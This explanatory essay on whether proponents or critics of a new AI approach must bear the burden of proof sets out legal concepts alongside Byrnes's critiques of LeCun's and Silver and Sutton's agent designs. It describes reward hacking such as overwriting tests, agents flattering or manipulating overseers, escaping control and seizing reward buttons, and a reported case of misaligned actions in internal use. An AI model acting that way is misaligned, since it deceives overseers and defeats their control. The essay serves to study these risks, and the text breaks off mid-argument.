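# Who Must Show That a New Approach to AI Is Safe or Dangerous Before It Is Scaled

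## What the dispute is about

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes find a new training method that works well in small experiments and must then decide whether to scale it, which means giving it much more computing power, data, training time or autonomy. Some researchers hold that the people who want to scale a new approach should first have to argue that it can be made safe. Others hold that the work should go ahead until a critic can show a concrete hazard, meaning a specific way the approach could cause harm, with a mechanism that others can examine or test.

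A team might train a small program with a new method and find that it beats older ones on a set of simulated tasks and does nothing alarming. The team would like to repeat the training with a thousand times the computing power and then give the resulting program access to real computers. A critic suspects that the larger program would learn to deceive its operators. Neither the critic nor the team can demonstrate that they are right, because the larger program does not exist yet. Someone must still choose between going ahead and waiting.

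### Burden of proof and standard of proof

Courts often have to decide cases on inconclusive evidence, and they do so by assigning the *burden of proof*. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* reproduces a dictionary definition, under which the burden determines which litigant loses if nobody produces evidence on a question or if the answer is too hard to find. Given the same evidence, a team that wants to scale a new AI approach does not scale it if the team carries the burden, but goes ahead if the critic does.

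The *standard of proof*, which is separate from the burden, is how strong the evidence must be for the side that carries the burden to succeed. A prosecutor and a civil plaintiff both usually carry the burden, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the plaintiff in most civil cases only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a scholarly article on court procedure, also distinguishes how confident a court must be from who has to bring the evidence, though it concedes that the line between the two is blurry.

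A hypothetical case shows how the burden and the standard of proof interact. Suppose a well-informed judge looks at the team's results and puts the chance of serious harm from scaling at 20 per cent. A rule that lets the team scale only if the judge is 95 per cent confident of safety blocks the run. A rule that stops the team only if the judge thinks harm is more likely than not allows it. The run also goes ahead if the team carries the burden but has to show only that safety is more likely than not, because the judge puts the chance of safety at 80 per cent. When the standard is 50 per cent for both sides, who carries the burden matters only if the judge is exactly undecided or has nothing to go on.

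So an argument about who must prove something can really be an argument about how much proof is enough. Someone who puts the burden on the team but would accept a plausible sketch of a safety argument may well be more permissive than someone who puts it on the critic but would stop the run on a modest suspicion. Nobody today can calculate a figure like the 20 per cent for a real training method, which is partly why people argue about the burden.

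Lawyers also split the burden into two duties. A party with the duty to produce evidence must offer enough to rationally support a finding in its favour, and the judge reads that evidence generously. A party with the duty to persuade must convince whoever decides. For the team, a duty to produce might mean writing down how the method works, what happened in the small runs and how the team expects to keep a larger system under control. A rather weak document could meet that duty. Under a duty to persuade, the team would have to wait until the reader was convinced.

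The two duties can fall on different sides. A rule could require the critic to produce a mechanism for harm and then the team to persuade the judge that the harm will not happen. A trial ends with a verdict, but a research team that fails to persuade the judge can run another small experiment and come back. The burden in research therefore also determines who pays for the next experiment and whose plans wait in the meantime.

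### Alignment, reinforcement learning and reward functions

The critic in the example fears a failure of *alignment*, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Many arguments about new approaches concern *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, usually called an agent, tries actions, receives a score and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The code that gives the score is the *reward function*.

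Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, explains the procedure in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika. In a game such as chess or Go, the agent learns only at the end whether it has won, so the training algorithm has to work backwards and assign credit or blame to individual moves. Chatbot developers use a simpler version in which people rate the system's answers and the system shifts towards the kind they rated highly.

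A reward function is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, gives a well-known example in *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). The designers wanted an agent playing the boat-racing video game *Coast Runners* to follow the race course, but it racked up points by spinning the boat in circles while on fire. Similarly, an agent that is rewarded when the code it writes passes a set of tests can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*.

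An agent can also go wrong when its reward function is fine. During training it learns to estimate which plans are good, and it chooses plans by that estimate because the real score arrives only after it acts. The estimate can be badly wrong in situations unlike those in training. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse to try an addictive drug because their learned judgement rejects it, even though their brains would register it as highly rewarding. People are glad to avoid the drug, but a programmer would be less happy if an agent's learned preferences drifted away from the reward function in a direction nobody chose. The next score normally corrects the estimate, but the correction comes too late if the plan was, for example, to copy the agent onto outside computers.

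Programmers deal with such failures as they find them. They could, for example, reward the boat for passing waypoints along the course. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop and thinks it is a good method for today's systems. But he thinks it will eventually fail, because an agent good enough at planning will treat the programmers' corrections as another obstacle to plan around. Whether he is right is one of the main points in dispute, and the boat example cannot settle it.

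### What has to be safe, and when

A *research direction* is a line of work on one way of building AI, not a single system. An example is LeCun's work on what he calls a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which a network learns a simplified representation of its input, such as a video, and makes predictions within that representation without trying to reproduce every pixel. Many laboratories could use this approach to train systems of different sizes for different purposes. Each trained model is a network that someone can run and test. A product is a model with an interface, rules about who may use it and usually some monitoring.

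The distinction limits the evidence that either side can bring. Engineers can test a model but not a whole research direction, so they have to reason about the direction from how its training works and from the systems that exist so far. One model's behavior, good or bad, does not show whether the direction is safe. The designers of the badly behaved boat, for example, could change the score and keep the method.

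Most work on showing that AI is safe concerns particular systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer deciding whether to pursue a new approach does not yet have a system or a deployment context.

Even within one project, a demand to "show that it is safe" changes its meaning as the work moves along.

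| Stage | What exists | What proponents would have to show | What critics would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | A description, perhaps some mathematics | A reasoned plan for aligning the systems that would follow | A mechanism by which such systems would go wrong |
| Small experiment | A weak model in a closed setting | That this experiment can do little damage | A way for even a weak model to do damage |
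| Large training run | A model whose abilities change as it trains | Reasons to expect good behaviour to survive the increase in scale, and containment in case it does not | A failure in smaller runs that seems likely to grow |
| Use inside the company | A capable model with access to the company's code and machines | That staff would notice and stop unauthorised actions | Misbehaviour in real or simulated work |
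| Release | A product with outside users | That the product is safe enough with strangers using it, including some who mean harm | A realistic route to misuse or failure |

People in this dispute can be arguing about different things. A team that says its small experiment is safe usually means the experiment itself, and is usually right. A critic who disagrees may mean everything the experiment could lead to. It makes no sense to demand test results at the idea stage, when there is nothing to test, but a reasoned plan alone would be weak grounds for releasing a product to millions of people.

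Developers' own policies also treat the stages differently. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, companies typically evaluate their models during training, before deployment and after deployment. The risk processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 apply to models released outside the company, but they apply to models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

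Internal use can still turn up problems of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that a model built for long-running tasks had pursued misaligned actions while staff were using it internally. OpenAI built a new monitor and replayed a small set of those situations. The monitor caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. This kind of evidence comes from letting a capable model do real work, so a team still deciding whether to train the model cannot have it.

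### The positions

Byrnes represents the view that proponents must make the first argument, although he does not put it in terms of a burden of proof. He was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, who had proposed agents that would learn mostly from their own experience. In a passage that Byrnes's post quotes, they suggested that user feedback could correct any misalignment by adjusting the reward function over time. Byrnes argues that this would not work. He asks them to publish a technical plan for public criticism, including a sketch of the code for the reward function. Good results in the meantime would not reassure him, because he expects such a programme to produce impressive demonstrations and profits right up to the level of ability at which it becomes dangerous. He also does not think that the good behaviour of today's chatbots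 carries over to these agents. In *Foom & Doom 2* he attributes the chatbots' helpfulness to imitation of human text, which the new agents would largely lack.

A person can ask proponents of a new approach for a safety argument without wanting to halt the field. Byrnes, for example, says that neither he nor anyone else has an adequate plan, but he guesses that a solution exists. When Liron Shapira interviewed him for *The Man Who Might Solve AI Alignment*, he again said that he wanted a technical plan for what code to write, and he explained why he is sceptical of a general pause in AI.

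LeCun comes close to the opposite view, though he doesn't use the language of burdens either. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, from his time as chief AI scientist at Meta, he compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made reliable through decades of careful work on actual engines. He said that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet, so nobody has begun to solve the engineering problem of making one safe. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a collection of his statements, he predicts that safety will come through "iterative refinement", with mistakes that may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. He thinks there is nothing concrete to debate until there is a "semi credible design". On this view, a critic who cannot point to a flaw in a real design has given no reason to stop.

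LeCun accepts that designers have to make their systems safe, and he proposes building fixed objectives into a system so that it cannot produce outputs that violate them. He places the duty later, in the course of building. Verdict, a technology news site, reports him telling the BBC that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it". A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a post that records one of his online debates, replied to a similar remark by distinguishing the belief that there is no threat from the belief that people will see the threat in time and stop. LeCun's position requires at least the second belief, which Byrnes's argument about agents that plan around correction directly challenges.

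An intermediate position is that the burden of proof should grow with scale. A team could run small experiments with hardly any justification but would have to make a stronger argument before each large increase in computing power or autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 takes a similar approach, but its requirements depend on the model's capabilities. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

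In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued at the time that pacing AI development should mean laboratories giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

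Under this arrangement, a team with only an idea and a weak model does not have to make a full safety argument. But the arrangement works only if small runs help predict how large ones will behave. If Byrnes is right that the worst failures appear only once an agent is capable enough to hide them, the evidence from smaller runs would look reassuring at every step before the dangerous one.

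## The argument that proponents must show how their approach can be made safe

If people cannot learn from small runs how a much more capable agent will behave, they have to judge a new approach largely from its design. Byrnes did this for two proposals by prominent researchers. Each describes a general way to build capable agents and includes a short account of what would make them behave well. Byrnes worked out what code each account seemed to imply, then asked what a very capable agent running that code would do.

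### LeCun's intrinsic cost module

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals, and sketched an agent with several modules loosely modelled on the brain. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A world model, which LeCun proposes to build with his JEPA networks, predicts the result of each possible action. A cost module turns each state into a single number for the agent's discomfort, and the agent picks actions that should keep this number low.

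LeCun's slides for an April 2022 talk set out the planning step. The agent starts in state s[0] and considers a sequence of actions a[0], a[1] and so on up to a[T−1]. The world model predicts the state that follows each action, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), and the cost module scores every predicted state. The planner then adjusts the actions to make the total

C(s[0]) + C(s[1]) + … + C(s[T])

as small as it can, and the agent carries out the first action or the first few. The agent need not have tried a plan before to choose it. The plan only has to look good to the world model and the cost module.

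Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the cost module into two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or violation of a built-in constraint on its behaviour. The other part is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun calls this network the critic, but "cost predictor" avoids confusion with the human critics in this dispute.

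In LeCun's examples of what the intrinsic cost might contain, a robot's discomfort could rise when its battery runs low, when something strikes it too hard or when it comes near a fire. It could fall when the robot stands up, meets a new situation, spends time with people, receives praise or perceives joy in people nearby. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost module to be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside interference can make the agent drift towards bad behaviour. But another module, the configurator, can modulate the intrinsic cost to make the agent behave differently at different times, so the agent's conduct would depend on the configurator as well as on the fixed terms.

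### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes replied in May 2023 with *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He first objects that some terms in LeCun's proposed cost function give the agent reasons to escape human control. He relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal makes the same few things useful, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing anyone from changing the goal.

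A robot that can foresee its owners' decisions may predict that they will one day decline to recharge its battery. A plan that relies on them for charging then has a higher expected cost than one in which the robot can charge itself without asking. The robot might first flatter its owners to keep them charging it, and later arrange its own power supply. The same reasoning applies to pain, because people might damage the robot or fail to protect it, and to curiosity, because people might not give it enough new things to do.

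This follows from the planning step and doesn't require malice, but it does require an agent that understands people and looks far ahead. A robot vacuum cleaner with the same battery term would just drive back to its dock.

Byrnes doubts that deleting the three terms would solve the problem. He thinks that curiosity may be essential for such an agent to learn at all, and that useful goals bring the problem back anyway. For example, an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. Another possible answer is that people feel hunger, pain and curiosity too, and can be lovely colleagues if others treat them well. Byrnes replies that treating sociopaths kindly does not make them kind in return, though they get hungry too, and that most people also have innate drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms.

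So a great deal depends on the social terms in LeCun's list, the ones about company, praise and other people's joy.

### A learned score for human happiness

LeCun's paper describes the social terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them, and he offered to revise his criticism if LeCun meant something else. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether the humans nearby are joyful, whether the robot is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain. Engineers combine the ratings, with pain counting against the total, and train a network to predict the combined score for new frames. They then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost module.

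An agent could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people into beds and keeping them on a heroin drip, because they would be joyful, free of pain and full of praise for it. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely, and he sees no strong reason to believe that it would not happen.

The technical difficulty is that the happiness network must score scenes, and the cost predictor must estimate the cost of plans, that are unlike anything in their training. Any network makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but a planner searching for low costs will tend to find the mistakes that make a plan look better than it is. If the cost predictor badly underestimates the cost of one plan in a million, a planner that compares ten plans will almost never encounter such an error, while one that searches through many millions will probably find one and select that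 plan. Byrnes imagines an agent that enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films and discovers a strange visual texture that produces an extremely high score.

Engineers could penalize the agent for unfamiliar plans. Byrnes thinks this idea has some promise, but he expects the obvious versions to severely impair the agent's ability to learn new things and do research, which is the main reason for building it.

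A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost module would receive the agent's internal summary of the world rather than raw video. This summary is a set of numbers that the perception module and the world model produce. LeCun's text supports the commenter's reading. Byrnes had considered this possibility and conceded that it might make the happiness network generalise better, though not perfectly. But it would also make the inputs harder for people to rate than video frames, because the numbers may partly encode how the agent is thinking about a scene. If someone feels physically well but is in mental distress, the right rating depends on which of the two the agent is representing. The world model also keeps learning, so the numbers could change their meaning while the intrinsic cost module stays fixed.

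Roman Leventov, another commenter, suggested training separate networks to translate the agent's internal states into readable text. He did not know how to train them alongside the cost predictor, but he thought this was a solvable engineering problem. He also thought the upper levels of the world model might have to stay almost unchanged for at least five years at a time, so that the public could adjust to the new kind of mind. A developer who accepted that condition would give up much of what makes a continually learning agent attractive.

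### Leventov's modified architecture

Leventov developed his reply in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023). He proposes an extra module, the Altruism Controller, to record how much the social and self-interested terms each contribute to the agent's decisions in different contexts. Saving energy would normally dominate when the agent plans a single arm movement, but the happiness of the people around it should count for more when it plans a whole day. If self-interested terms had an unusually large influence on a plan, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure the part that proposes actions.

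Leventov admits that this gives no absolute guarantee, because the controller might fail or the agent might tamper with it. He adds that safety cannot be assured if an agent can tamper with itself, because it could also alter the supposedly immutable intrinsic cost. He considers that problem unsolved and agrees with those who criticize LeCun's confidence about it, though he treats it as separate from Byrnes's main argument. He thinks no other practical approach to alignment is provably safe either, so rejecting LeCun's design on that ground alone would be unfair.

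Leventov also suggested adding components that check whether a plan shows good discipline in ethics, science, psychology and other fields. Byrnes answered that he could not see, even vaguely, what code this meant. He still did not know what to write when he set aside disagreement about ethics by supposing that only one opinionated person, Alice, mattered. In response, Leventov proposed training the agent on the outputs of a system based on a language model.

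Byrnes has shown that LeCun's paper does not explain how to write a safe intrinsic cost and that one natural way of filling the gap looks dangerous, but not that every way would fail. In the legal terms introduced earlier, LeCun has not met a duty to produce an argument, and Leventov has at least started to. It is much more doubtful, by Leventov's own account, that he could meet a duty to persuade.

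### Rewards that adapt to the user

The second exchange concerns a design in which the reward can change. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience rather than from human data. They would base the agents' rewards on measurable quantities in the world, such as profit, exam results or energy consumption. Because an agent that maximised only one of these would not do what each user wants, they suggest using a neural network to choose and combine measurements to suit the user's goal.

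One of their examples is a user who asks the agent to "improve my fitness". The network might build a reward from the user's heart rate, sleep duration and number of steps. For a simplified illustration, leave out the heart rate and suppose that the network settles on this daily reward:

reward = 0.5 × (steps ÷ 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep ÷ 8)

A day with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep earns a reward of 1. The agent tries different ways of helping, perhaps reminders or a better training plan, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever raises the reward. The user occasionally says how satisfied she is, and this feedback adjusts the network. If she is sleeping well but feels unfit, the network might give more weight to steps.

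Byrnes points out that the agent can raise the reward without making the user fitter. If it attaches her step tracker to a paint shaker to register 100,000 steps, the reward in the simplified example jumps to 5.5. It could drug her so that the tracker records more sleep. A very capable agent could force her to do endless cardio and stop her from switching it off. Silver and Sutton's other example, a user who wants to learn Spanish, has much the same problem. If the reward depends on an exam in five years, the agent could gain by amassing money and then bribing or threatening the examiner.

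Silver and Sutton might answer that this leaves out the second level of their design. In it, an inner process trains the agent to maximise the current reward, while an outer process changes the reward to increase the user's satisfaction. When the user finds her tracker on the paint shaker, she complains and the network reduces the weight on steps. If the agent then turns to sleeping pills, she complains again. With a weak agent, this is ordinary debugging and could well produce a useful fitness coach.

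In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes's main objection to the two-level version is that a clever method for choosing among reward functions does not help if a capable agent would behave dangerously under every one of them. In his example, the network chooses weights for 100 different measurements, so every possible reward function is a point in what he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". He says that the paper he is criticizing is vague and that he may have misread the design.

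Silver and Sutton also mention in a footnote that human feedback could serve as the agent's single overall reward. Byrnes replies that the agent could then get more reward by coercing or manipulating the person who gives the feedback.

Byrnes claims that all the available reward functions are bad. He supports this with examples and general reasoning but has no proof. He invites proponents to write down a reward function so that he can show how an agent would exploit it. This is fair, since proponents with a good reward function could answer him by publishing it. But the standard of proof is unclear. An imaginative critic can nearly always think of some way for an all-powerful agent to abuse a rule, so a proponent needs to know how capable the critic assumes the agent is and how likely the abuse has to be to count against the reward function.

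A shorter time limit would reduce an agent's incentive to gather power. An agent rewarded for the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to spend years doing so. Byrnes accepts this but notes that a short limit also removes the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. He contrasts Silver and Sutton, who welcome agents that find effective strategies people do not understand, with other Google DeepMind researchers, who try to prevent such strategies with a training method called MONA. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and thinks that truly general AI will probably need long-term goals.

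### What Silver and Sutton have said about the risk

In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver said he did not want to claim to have the answers and that "an enormous amount of research" was still needed to make such a system safe. He suggested that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress if it started covering the world with paperclips, and would change course. He thought such a system might eventually be safer than today's AI because it could adapt, but added that "we're not there yet".

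Byrnes objects that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could suppress the signs. Both agree that nobody has a finished solution, but they disagree about what should happen in the meantime. Silver treats alignment as research to do along the way, while Byrnes wants the written plan first and thinks that without one Silver should present the whole prospect as a danger.

In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton asked whether people were right to feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet", and suggested that the hostility might come from the people who worry. Byrnes notes that Sutton is not as cautious about his own predictions of what future agents will be able to do. Sutton bases those predictions on how the algorithms work, and Byrnes wants to predict the agents' motives in the same way.

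I think that is largely right as a point about method, although a prediction about abilities can succeed where a prediction about motives fails.

 

People may understand why a training method makes agents better at tasks but still be unsure what those agents will pursue in untested situations.

### The order of research

Byrnes says that researchers should halt all other work on a programme like LeCun's until they know how to give the agent acceptable motives. He maintains this even though he anticipates that readers will find his criticism unfair, since LeCun wrote a vision paper to attract comments. Readers may also see no reason to single out the intrinsic cost, because every module in the paper is harder to build than the brief description suggests.

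Byrnes gives three reasons. The first is that the problem may have no solution, in which case the programme can only produce a recipe for agents that nobody should build. He regards the existence of kind and cooperative people as decent but not conclusive evidence that kind brain-like machines are possible. For all he knows, a person becomes kind only by growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed, and developers could hardly reproduce those conditions for an AI.

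Second, a solution may take a long time to find, even if researchers can learn by trial and error. Byrnes reports only gradual progress after years of work on the problem.

Thirdly, if researchers finish the other modules first, they may discover and even publish a way to build capable, self-interested agents before anyone knows how to build friendly ones, and nobody could undo that discovery.

The third reason depends on how long each part takes. Suppose the other modules take ten years and the motivation problem takes fifteen. If both lines of work start today, people will know how to build capable agents five years before they know how to make them safe. If the motivation problem takes only five years, working on both at once creates no such gap. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a reason for caution. But a proponent could accept all three of Byrnes's reasons and still prefer to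 work on both problems in parallel and promise not to scale until the motivation problem is solved. Byrnes's rule applies earlier, when the approach is still an idea.

Leventov doubts that people can solve the problem first without help from AI. He thinks LeCun's design could work, but only after an enormous amount of new science in fields such as ethics and cognitive science. He expects that science to require an AI system built to assist alignment research. That system could come from a different approach, so his view does not require scaling LeCun's. He agrees that researchers should not pursue the programme if the problem proves unsolvable. In the meantime, he recommends studying the design as practice for checking the alignment research that AI systems will produce.

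Byrnes doubts that rewarding agents for alignment research is a good way to get it. In the comments on *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that the agent would learn to produce work that convinces its judges, whether or not the work is correct. He says alignment researchers have disagreed for a long time, so some of them must have found wrong arguments convincing.

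A commenter there suggested that developers might have to solve much of the problem of agents gaming their rewards before they could build extremely capable ones, because agents that do this also make bad products. They write papers that look good but are wrong and code that passes tests but does not work. The commenter noted that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, succeeded in a setting where cheating the score was hardly possible.

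Byrnes answers that an owner could reward the agent by pressing a button. The owner could tell the agent to earn a billion dollars, wait until the money was in the bank, check for problems and then press the button. This would reward real success without anyone having to define good conduct in code, and it would keep working until the agent was able to seize the button. It requires agents that can learn from rare and delayed rewards. Byrnes says that nobody has yet invented good enough algorithms for this, but he expects them before truly general AI. If he is right, commercial pressure would lead companies to solve the part of the problem that keeps them from making a profit, but not the rest.

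### The comparison with a new species

To show why motivation deserves priority, Byrnes asks readers to imagine a position paper on using bioengineering to create a new intelligent species. The paper gives a few vague sentences on how to make the species care about people or stay under human control. On inspection, the methods it describes would probably produce something like a population of highly capable sociopaths. Byrnes thinks it is common sense to reject the reply that there are still many details to work out.

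Byrnes's comparison is fair in one respect, because he compares one paper with another and does not treat an early proposal as a finished system. LeCun, Silver and Sutton also say they are aiming for very capable autonomous agents. Someone who promotes a research direction because it could lead to superhuman ability is poorly placed to dismiss questions about superhuman agents as premature.

But the species in the example is assumed to be intelligent, whereas LeCun's design may never work, or may produce nothing more capable than a good household robot. Readers who expect that outcome will find the comparison overblown. Another difference is that bioengineers start with animals whose drives evolved over millions of years, while AI designers write the reward function themselves. LeCun could fairly count this as an advantage, but it only helps if somebody knows what reward function to write.

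People may also recoil from the bioengineering project for reasons that have little to do with control, such as worries about the creatures' suffering, the surrounding ecology or tampering with life at all. Some of the example's force probably comes from these worries, which do not carry over neatly to software. The comparison therefore supports the claim that proponents need more than a few sentences about motives if their approach is likely to produce agents as capable and independent as a new species, but it does not show that a particular approach is likely to do so.

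### The evidence from language models

People who use chatbots have seen capable AI systems behave rather well. Byrnes accepts this as some evidence about such systems, saying that if Google's Gemini seems basically nice, people can take that as a reason for optimism about today's language models, with caveats.

He credits their imitation of human text. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of human text and then outputs its predictions, so learning how people write directly leads it to write as they do. An agent that learns by reinforcement has no such mechanism. If it watches a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if its own rewards have made it want ice cream. Similarly, it can learn that people value honesty without coming to value it.

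One caveat is that unusual inputs can make a language model behave strangely. Another is that developers increasingly add reinforcement learning after the first stage of training, and Byrnes wrote in 2025 that this was causing a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour. So his concession covers language models to the extent that they still get their abilities from imitation.

Byrnes returned to the question in February 2026 with *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), written as a dialogue with an invented optimist. The optimist tells him that he cannot declare an unprecedented belief to be the default and "push the burden of proof" onto everyone who disagrees. Byrnes accepts the challenge and argues for his belief.

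An AI able to found companies or invent new sciences cannot be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it finds actions that work. It may imitate people who already know what to do, or it may have goals and search for actions that achieve them. An AI that imitates people tends to pick up their decency along with their skill. An AI that searches for whatever achieves its goal is ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it, so "it's bad to lie" easily becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes believes that imitation alone can never take an AI far beyond what people already know, and he concludes that superintelligence will have to come from goal-directed search.

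Commenters disputed the last step. One suggested that language models with added reinforcement learning might become goal-directed but keep the human-like goals they had learned by imitation. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress as humanity has, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He expects that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that this would gradually dilute the influence of the original human text. The commenter replied that people also invent things by pursuing goals, that not all of them are ruthless, and that a model might learn to imitate this process too.

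Nobody has run anything like the sealed-world experiment, so this part of the argument remains theoretical, but it matters less for the two designs discussed here. LeCun's agent would choose actions by planning, and Silver and Sutton's would learn mostly from rewards, so neither could rely on imitation for decent motives. For these designs, Byrnes mainly needs his claim that goal-directed search is ruthless by default. The many recorded cases of simple agents gaming their scores support that claim, but those agents had little or no understanding of people. Extending the evidence to very capable agents still requires an argument about how the algorithms work.

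### The 2026 version of the rule

Byrnes states his position most directly in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)*, from July 2026. He says nobody should use reinforcement learning (RL) and search to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, unless someone first finds "a much better plan for making it friendly". He thinks people who are now making such systems more powerful should instead work out whether and how anyone could use them safely.

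Byrnes calls the approach terrifying but not guaranteed to be fatal. He compares it to space travel, which is also terrifying because it involves strapping people to a huge tank of burning fuel, yet people do it anyway. Enthusiasts and sceptics of space travel can both study how a rocket might kill its crew. The comparison makes him seem less opposed to the technology. However, a rocket engineer can usually explain in some detail how the crew will survive, and Byrnes's complaint is that nobody can yet do the same for these agents.

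In the post, he supports work on testing AI systems for deception, but he considers tests plainly insufficient if the developers have no idea how to build an honest system. He compares them to a gadget that shows someone running from a bear whether the bear means harm. To satisfy him, proponents would have to explain why their training method should give an agent good motives.

A learned judge, such as the neural network Silver and Sutton propose to use as the reward function, would not be enough either. Byrnes imagines paying a resourceful woman to get the highest possible marks from a language model that judges her actions, and giving her years to practise. He expects she would find a very effective way to trick the judge. A capable agent training against a learned reward would be in much the same position.

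"Much better plan" is a high but vague standard. Byrnes has said elsewhere that there should be a strong reason to believe the resulting agent would not want to kill people. That is closer to a duty to persuade than a duty to produce evidence. He says nobody has such a plan yet, so his rule would stop the programme for an unknown length of time, which he accepts.

### The companies now pursuing these approaches

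Companies are now pursuing the research directions in both papers. Byrnes's July 2026 post lists LeCun's AMI Labs, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton's Oak Lab among the efforts to build general AI through reinforcement learning and search. He also includes brain-inspired projects, including one at Astera, his employer. *Learning from experience* (2026), a sympathetic commentary on Silver and Sutton's paper, reports that Silver wants his company to build a superintelligence that learns endlessly and discovers the foundations of all knowledge by itself.

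Byrnes groups these companies by method and does not review what each has written about safety, so being on his list is not evidence that a company lacks a safety plan. His criticisms indicate what such a plan would need to contain. AMI Labs, if it keeps to the 2022 design, would have to specify the terms of the intrinsic cost, explain why the cost predictor should remain accurate when a powerful planner searches for its errors, and say what prevents the agent from altering either part. Ineffable Intelligence, if it uses rewards of the kind Silver and Sutton described, would have to specify how the reward network learns and what stops a capable agent from manipulating the user who supplies the feedback.

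## The argument that critics must first show a concrete hazard

LeCun would probably say that it is too early to ask such questions. On Twitter he predicted that aligning AI will be manageable and less difficult than many people claim, but added that until somebody has a design for human-level AI, "it's mere speculation". He also compared today's discussions of AI safety to discussions of airliner safety in 1890. Sutton was similarly impatient in his remark about AIs that do not exist yet. Dileep George, a Google DeepMind researcher whom Byrnes disagreed with in 2024, expects people to notice problems and adapt as AI gradually develops.

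None of them says that critics carry the burden of proof. But each would let the work go ahead while the danger remains unspecified, which in practice puts the burden on whoever wants to stop it. Four arguments for this are easy to confuse, but a person can accept one and reject the rest. The arguments are that safety engineering needs a working design, that nobody can refute a vague fear, that past alarms about technology were often wrong, and that developers will fix misbehaviour anyway because it makes their products worse.

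### Safety engineering needs a design

LeCun says engineers develop every new technology in the same way. They build a prototype, try it at a small scale, deploy it to a limited extent, fix the problems and then deploy it more widely, which is when governments set safety standards.

If human-level AI comes from an approach that nobody has found yet, safety work on chatbots may prove irrelevant. An engineer in 1890 who wanted to protect future airline passengers would not have known what would power the machine or how high it would fly. She could have spent years making steam-driven balloons safer without helping those passengers. Byrnes partly agrees, since he also thinks that human-level AI will probably need algorithms unlike those of language models. So does George, who compares language models to airships and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers.

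But the lack of a design weakens predictions of safety as much as predictions of danger. LeCun's prediction that alignment will be manageable also concerns a machine that has not been designed. If both sides are speculating, the lack of a design is no reason to place the burden of proof on one rather than the other.

LeCun considers arguments about risks and safety mechanisms premature until there is "a basic design & basic demos" of systems that could credibly reach human-level intelligence. This rule is usable, but proponents have a good deal of control over when it takes effect. A company could tell investors that its design is a credible route to human-level AI while telling critics that it is only a sketch. It would be fairer to hold proponents to the claims they make when raising money.

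People can also examine part of a design before the rest exists. Byrnes gives a deliberately silly example about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games. If its programmers always set the reward to zero, it would make random moves forever and would never start trying to help the ghosts in *Pac-Man*. Predicting what a very capable agent would do with a complicated reward is far harder, but the example shows that people can sometimes work out how an algorithm will behave without running it.

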